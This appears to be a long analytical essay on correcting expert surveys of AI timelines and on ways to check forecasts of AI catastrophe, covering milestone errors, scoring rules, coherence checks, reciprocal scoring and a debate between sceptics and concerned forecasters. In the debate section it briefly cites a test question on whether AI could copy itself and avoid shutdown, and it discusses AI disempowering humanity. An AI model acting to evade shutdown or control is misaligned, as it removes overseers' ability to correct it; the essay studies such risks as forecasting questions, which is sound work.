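The 2024 survey's own milestones would be the best source for the factor, but less than two years have passed since the respondents answered. The most striking early result is in mathematics. The respondents' median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, or 29 years away. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that AI had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

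If the proof is correct, the actual wait was about 1.75 years and the ratio is 0.06, a very large error by the researchers. But nobody has formally validated the proof yet. If the analyst records the milestone as unreached in the meantime, its ratio is "more than 0.06", which gives almost no information.

The wording also leaves room for dispute. Todd says the question asks about an unsolved problem "like" a Millennium problem, so another important result might count even if this proof fails. He says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the papers include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if a result is correct, someone would have to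 judge whether the problem was famous enough.

Other experts also expected slower progress in mathematics. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Assisting is easier than solving the problem, so the late date in AI Impacts' survey was probably not only due to its wording or sample.

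Until experts agree on whether the milestone has been reached, the analyst can estimate k twice, once assuming it has and once assuming it hasn't. Either way, a ratio of 0.06 can't apply to every forecast, because it would shorten the 17-year wait for HLMI to one year and put HLMI at about the start of 2026, which has already passed.

The 2023 survey has milestones that analysts could test sooner. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site and fine-tune a large language model (train it further for a particular purpose). If a system passes a fair test in 2026, the forecast was too late. If none does, the forecast could still be right. The date when a system could first have passed matters more than the date of the test, and may be months or years earlier.

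### From three years to seventeen

Short forecasts can support very different corrections to a long one. Suppose researchers expected several milestones to take three years and AI reached each of them in two. Two rules would fit these results equally well. If advances take two-thirds as long as forecast, the 17-year wait for HLMI shrinks to about 11 years, which moves HLMI to 2036. If advances arrive one year earlier than forecast, HLMI moves only to 2041.

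To choose between the rules, the analyst needs milestones with forecast waits of different lengths. Ten-year forecasts that also came true in two-thirds of the time would support multiplying, while ten-year forecasts that came true after nine years would support subtracting. For now, any record from the 2024 survey covers less than two years, so the only errors analysts can confirm in its longer forecasts are early arrivals.

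### HLMI depends on the slowest task

Because HLMI covers every task, it arrives only when machines master the last one. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi emphasises that this is a very high bar and includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Correcting the HLMI forecast by the average error on individual tasks can therefore move it in the wrong direction.

Suppose there were only three tasks, and researchers expected machines to master mathematics in 2034, legal work in 2038 and plumbing in 2042. The actual waits turn out to be 0.1, 0.7 and 1.2 times as long as forecast. Applying the average factor of 0.67 would move HLMI from 2042 to 2036. But HLMI requires all three tasks, so it would arrive when machines master plumbing in 2045, three years later than the researchers expected, even though progress on the other two tasks was faster than expected.

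The correction factor for HLMI should therefore be based particularly on the tasks that AI looks likely to master last. Robotics progressed more slowly than researchers expected in 2016, so mathematics and programming alone are a poor basis for the correction. AI that is very good at both might still speed up robotics research and so bring the slowest tasks forward, but nobody can estimate by how much from mathematics results alone.

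### Researchers who have already adjusted

Respondents in December 2024 had seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT. They may already have corrected their own forecasts, in which case the analyst would be correcting the same error twice.

The earlier surveys show how this could happen. The combined forecast in 2022 put HLMI 37 years away. Multiplying that by 0.67 gives about 25 years, or 2047, which is the date the 2023 respondents gave. An analyst who had estimated the factor from the 2022 forecasts and applied it to the 2023 survey would have moved the date to about 2039. Changes in the sample may explain part of the move to 2047, so the match doesn't prove that the respondents had corrected their bias.

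The late date predicted for solving a famous mathematics problem suggests that any correction was incomplete. If the proof holds, seeing earlier errors didn't prevent a very large new one. Seeing them may have helped more with HLMI, where most people had seen earlier forecasts and public debate about them.

AI Impacts published the answers 21 months after collecting them, and researchers would probably answer differently now. Adjusting the date they forecast for news since 2024 updates an old forecast but doesn't correct a bias. The same adjustment would be wrong for a new survey whose respondents already knew the news.

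These doubts are a reason for a smaller correction, made by shrinking the factor towards 1. Halving the logarithm of 0.67 moves HLMI to 2039, and using a tenth of the logarithm moves it to 2041. Because there is no record of how this survey's errors carry over to long forecasts, a shift of one to three years is easier to defend than one of six.

### When the wording matters more than the factor

The corrected dates in the first table span 14 years, from 2036 to 2050. But Portfolio gives 2098 as the same survey's date for automating every occupation. Multiplying both waits by 0.67 gives 2036 for tasks and 2074 for occupations, which narrows the gap only from 56 years to 38. An analyst who corrects the HLMI date but ignores the occupations question leaves an error much larger than the small one the correction may have removed.

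AI Impacts keeps each respondent on the same answer format, either years or probabilities, throughout the survey. As a test, an analyst can therefore estimate a separate factor for each format from the milestone answers in that format, then apply it to the matching HLMI answers.

In 2023, the typical wait for HLMI was 20 years among people asked to name years and 40 years among people asked to give probabilities. Suppose milestones took as long as the first group expected, but only half as long as the second group expected. The correction factors would be 1 and 0.5, and both corrected waits would be 20 years. This agreement would be good evidence that the correction had removed an effect of the question format. If the corrected waits were still far apart, the analyst should report both.

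AI Impacts advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and the same caution applies to a corrected date, because changing 2042 to 2036 doesn't make the forecast more precise.

### What a survey should publish

An analyst can repeat these calculations only if the organisers release enough information. AI Impacts already provides much of it by publishing anonymised answers. According to *reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, anyone can analyse the data with the open-source code that Adamczewski released with his reanalysis of the 2023 survey. Analysts can also use the individual answers to check the judgment calls that Adamczewski identified in combining them.

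For later correction, organisers should publish:

- **Each respondent's answers, question format and survey date.** The three points for every milestone and for HLMI should stay linked, so that analysts can see whether people who were too slow on milestones also gave later HLMI dates.
- **An anonymous code for people who answer more than one round.** This would separate changes of opinion from changes in the sample without revealing names.
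- **The number of answers to each question.** AI Impacts sends most questions to only 5–50% of respondents. If it did so in 2024, between about 80 and 790 of the 1,580 respondents saw a typical question, and the smaller number would leave much more room for chance.
- **The full list of milestones, including any that the organisers later drop or reword.** AI Impacts has made minor edits to task descriptions to keep them accurate. An analyst needs both versions, because a small change can make a milestone easier or harder to reach.
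- **A test for each milestone and a named judge.** For a mathematical proof, the organisers should decide in advance whether the relevant date is the announcement, a computer check or acceptance by mathematicians.
- **A dated status for every milestone at regular intervals.** "Not reached by October 2026" is usable information, whereas a blank could mean that nobody has checked.

Organisers should also say what would cancel a forecast. The HLMI question assumes that science continues "without major negative disruption". If a war or a ban on AI research delays HLMI until 2060, analysts will have to decide whether the 2042 forecast was wrong or its condition failed. Defining "major" in advance would make that decision depend less on whether they like the result.

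Finally, the milestone forecasts should come out soon after the survey, even if the full analysis takes longer. In the 21 months before AI Impacts published the 2024 results, AI may have reached some milestones that nobody outside the project knew to watch for. Analysts have to date those milestones afterwards, when they know which dates would make the researchers' forecasts look too late.

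## Checking forecasts of AI catastrophe

Analysts can score researchers' forecasts of the milestones leading to HLMI before HLMI itself arrives. But they have almost nothing to score for forecasts that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, so they have to use indirect checks. A panel can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong.

### Why ordinary scoring fails

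Suppose one group gives a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 20%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the first group will have a much better Brier score. But the first forecast gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the second gave it 80%, so it is only 1.25 times as likely under the first. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then be only 56% confident in the first. Repeated events would provide stronger evidence, but this one can happen only once, and the result will come too late to help anyone who has to act on the forecasts now.

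Extinction adds another problem, because nobody would be left to calculate the scores. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p gets a Brier score of p² if humanity survives and no score if it doesn't. Forecasters therefore get the best score by reporting zero, even if they believe the chance is 20%. According to the forum post *Is it so much to ask*, some forecasters have joked about betting low for this reason. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) adds that good short-term proxies for such long-run outcomes are hard to find.

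### Current estimates

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The question set no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

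A minority of high answers accounts for most of that mean. Half the respondents said 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points, and the other half must have averaged at least 27%. About one respondent in twenty said 70% or more. If they had all said 5% instead, the mean would have fallen to 13% or lower, and the median would still have been 5%. A linear pool gives the mean for a yes-or-no event, so using a pool instead of a median triples the headline risk before any correction for bias.

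The table compares this survey with the 2022 forecasting tournament and a 2023 debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organised between sceptics and people concerned about AI.

| Source | Event | Median estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | AI researchers 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
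| Debate, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |

Different definitions explain some of the differences between forecasts. One commenter on the 2023 debate thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters' median.

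Answers of zero also complicate averaging. An analyst might prefer the geometric mean for such small numbers because it averages their logarithms, but a single zero makes the result zero. On the tournament's extinction questions, 3–6% of the answers were zero, most of them from superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves these answers out of its averages, which excludes the most confident sceptics.

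### Does short-run accuracy help?

If the most accurate short-term forecasters agreed about AI risk, their view would deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a strong relationship, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. *The forecasting proficiency test* says it takes on the order of 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The tournament's participants were also hard to tell apart, since only 0.18 standard deviations separated its most and least accurate groups. Luck in the accuracy scores hides part of any real relationship:

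observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If it were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be significant, so the test would miss the relationship about four times in ten. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.33, which the test would almost certainly detect.

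The tournament therefore doesn't support the claim that AI risk is low because better forecasters say so, or the claim that it is high because people who foresaw AI progress say so. Nor does it show that forecasting skill is irrelevant. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. If the two camps expect much the same over the next few years, resolving even a thousand short-term questions would do little to show which is right about 2100.

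### Coherence across dates and causes

An organiser can check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't exceed the chance of one by 2100, and the chance of an AI catastrophe can't exceed the chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

LEAP asked suitable questions in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related one, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

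| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians rise over time, as they should. The rapid row implies a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 but only 0.1% a year after that. Someone who expects the yearly risk to stay at 0.2% should forecast about 14% by 2100. The experts' lower figure makes sense only if the yearly risk falls, perhaps because people learn to control AI, and the organisers could ask the experts whether they expect this.

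The institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total catastrophe risk. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Calculating the share separately for each expert matters because the median answers to different questions can be inconsistent with each other even when every expert's own answers are consistent.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey appears to be inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median probability of 10% that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. This is twice the median that a separate random group gave for AI advances in general causing the same outcomes. The first risk is part of the second, so it can't be more likely. No individual gave both answers, but random groups should not differ in this direction. Perhaps the narrower wording brought a particular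 story to mind.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same few disasters accounted for all 18, it could be little more than 10%.

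LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if one happened, it would be by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower than the other panel's. The two panels agree only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely. This disagreement will be partly resolved within five years, unlike a disagreement about extinction.

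Coherent forecasts can still be too high or too low overall. If every expert divided all their probabilities by ten, their answers would be just as coherent. An organiser who gave more weight to coherent experts could favour people who consistently apply one wrong idea.

### Percentages or odds

People may find it hard to express very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as a percentage or as odds of the form "1 in X", with examples of unlikely events for comparison. The answers in odds were about a million times lower, which is like the difference between 2% and 1 in 50 million.

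Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may answer 1% because it is the smallest percentage they normally use. The odds format makes it easier to give a smaller probability. But the examples may have lowered answers as much as percentages had raised them. The organisers could separate the two effects by testing each format on two random groups, one shown only very unlikely examples and the other shown examples ranging from a coin toss to a lightning strike.

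Experts and superforecasters would probably change their answers less than the public did, since many already had an opinion on the subject or often work with probabilities. But even a thousandfold drop in their estimates would change the debate. A reader's reply to the institute's research plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests using comparative judgments and giving less weight to people who handle small probabilities badly.

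These experiments test whether an answer depends on how the question is asked. They can't show which answer is right, and a list of tiny reference risks could make a panel agree on a tiny probability. Seed questions about rare accidents would identify people who misuse small probabilities, but someone who knows exactly how often lightning kills people may know nothing about AI.

### Predicting another group's forecast

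Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts when no outcome is available. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to search carefully for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could all settle for a lazy answer. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person whom the others know will do the serious work, so that matching that person requires the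 same effort.

They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

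| Incentive | Error of median forecasts | Error of whole distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal score | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two scored groups were about equally accurate on the first measure, but the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse on the second. Both did better than the group with no incentive. This is encouraging for short-term questions, but the participants were trying to match superforecasters with proven skill at that kind of question, and no panel has such a record for AI catastrophe.

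Karger and colleagues' model shows what happens without one. Suppose a forecaster believes the true answer is t and expects the others to say m. If she gives weight α to being right and π to winning the prize, her best report is

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's information is right on average, so t and m are equal and the prize does no harm. But the prize can do harm if the other forecasters share an error. If a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about accuracy, she reports 3.25%. The scoring rule rewards her for hiding most of what she knows. The same applies if the others overestimate the risk.

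Large teams that share information can reduce the risk that forecasters miss a relevant fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't help with unreleased results that only a lab's employees have seen.

The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This mistake would lower their reciprocal scores, but it doesn't show that their own forecasts about AI were wrong.

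AI models show how easily forecasters can agree without independent evidence. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Two groups of such models would predict each other's answers very well, whatever the true risk.

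### Linking catastrophe to nearer events

Another approach is to find an event that will resolve soon and ask how it would change the risk. If C is the catastrophe and X is the nearer event, a consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

P(C) = P(X) × P(C given X) + P(not X) × P(C given not X)

In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a nearer event a 20% chance. They would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent because their weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25. Once the deadline for the nearer event passes, analysts can score the 20% forecast and check whether the forecaster changes their risk estimate as they said they would.

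McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find informative questions of this kind, and produced 75. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which researchers and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark progress. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

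Neither approach tests the two conditional probabilities. If everyone wrongly believes that a certain safety result makes catastrophe unlikely, they will all lower their estimates when that result arrives and appear responsive to evidence.

Even a clear result can reveal little. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. A "yes" would also not show whether AGI is dangerous.

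### Sceptics and the concerned

The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff of the project's funder and other members of the Effective Altruism community had recommended the 11 experts who made up the concerned group. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

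The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small convergence had other causes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The debate tested whether the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. Misunderstanding now looks like an unlikely cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

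The two groups differed mainly about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Their forecasts for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

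Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%.

Another informative question was whether forecasters' own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be sensible, because they can have new information, but it can also spread an error through a group. If the two sides had converged, an organiser who rewarded agreement could not have told whether good arguments or social pressure had caused the convergence.

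### Two corrections in opposite directions

Experts and superforecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Using that error to raise their estimates of catastrophe requires assuming that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely by a known amount. LEAP's experts agree that faster progress raises the risk. LEAP's figures for 2100 put the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, so an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate an overall risk of 3.6%. If past errors justify doubling the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the overall risk rises to 5.2%. Applying the benchmark error directly to the catastrophe forecast could produce a far larger increase.

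The same correction barely changes the sceptics' forecast. They already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so making it certain would raise their forecast from 0.12% to about 0.13%, if all their risk comes from worlds with powerful AI. To justify a large increase, the analyst would have to show that the sceptics underestimate how dangerous such AI would be or how soon it would become dangerous, and a benchmark score can't show either. Faster progress might also produce frightening accidents early enough for governments to act, as some LEAP panelists expected.

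The argument for lowering the estimates is that people tend to overstate small probabilities. The experiment with odds gives some reason to suspect this, but it shows only that at least one format is misleading. To justify lowering the estimates, the analyst also has to assume that the odds format gives more accurate answers and that experts respond to it as the public did.

Resolved forecasts don't settle whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high or too low. Good Judgment Project forecasters gave too much probability to changes from the status quo, but those changes were not rare. The Ebola experts gave too little probability to the largest case counts, which are the closest match to a catastrophe.

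A standard correction could also widen the disagreement. Doubling the log odds, as in the section on past errors, would lower the concerned group's 20% to about 6% and the sceptics' 0.12% to about 1 in 700,000. The higher estimate would then be more than 40,000 times the lower one, up from roughly 170 times. An analyst would need evidence that both groups distort probabilities in the same way before applying the same correction to both, and the debate provided none.

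Both arguments can be right, since experts could underestimate AI progress while overstating the probability of disaster. An analyst applying both corrections would need to know how large each should be, and there are no resolved catastrophe forecasts to estimate either from. An analyst who still wants to adjust a panel's 5% should publish the original figure beside the new one and state the assumed link between progress and catastrophe, such as "rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely", so that readers can substitute their own.
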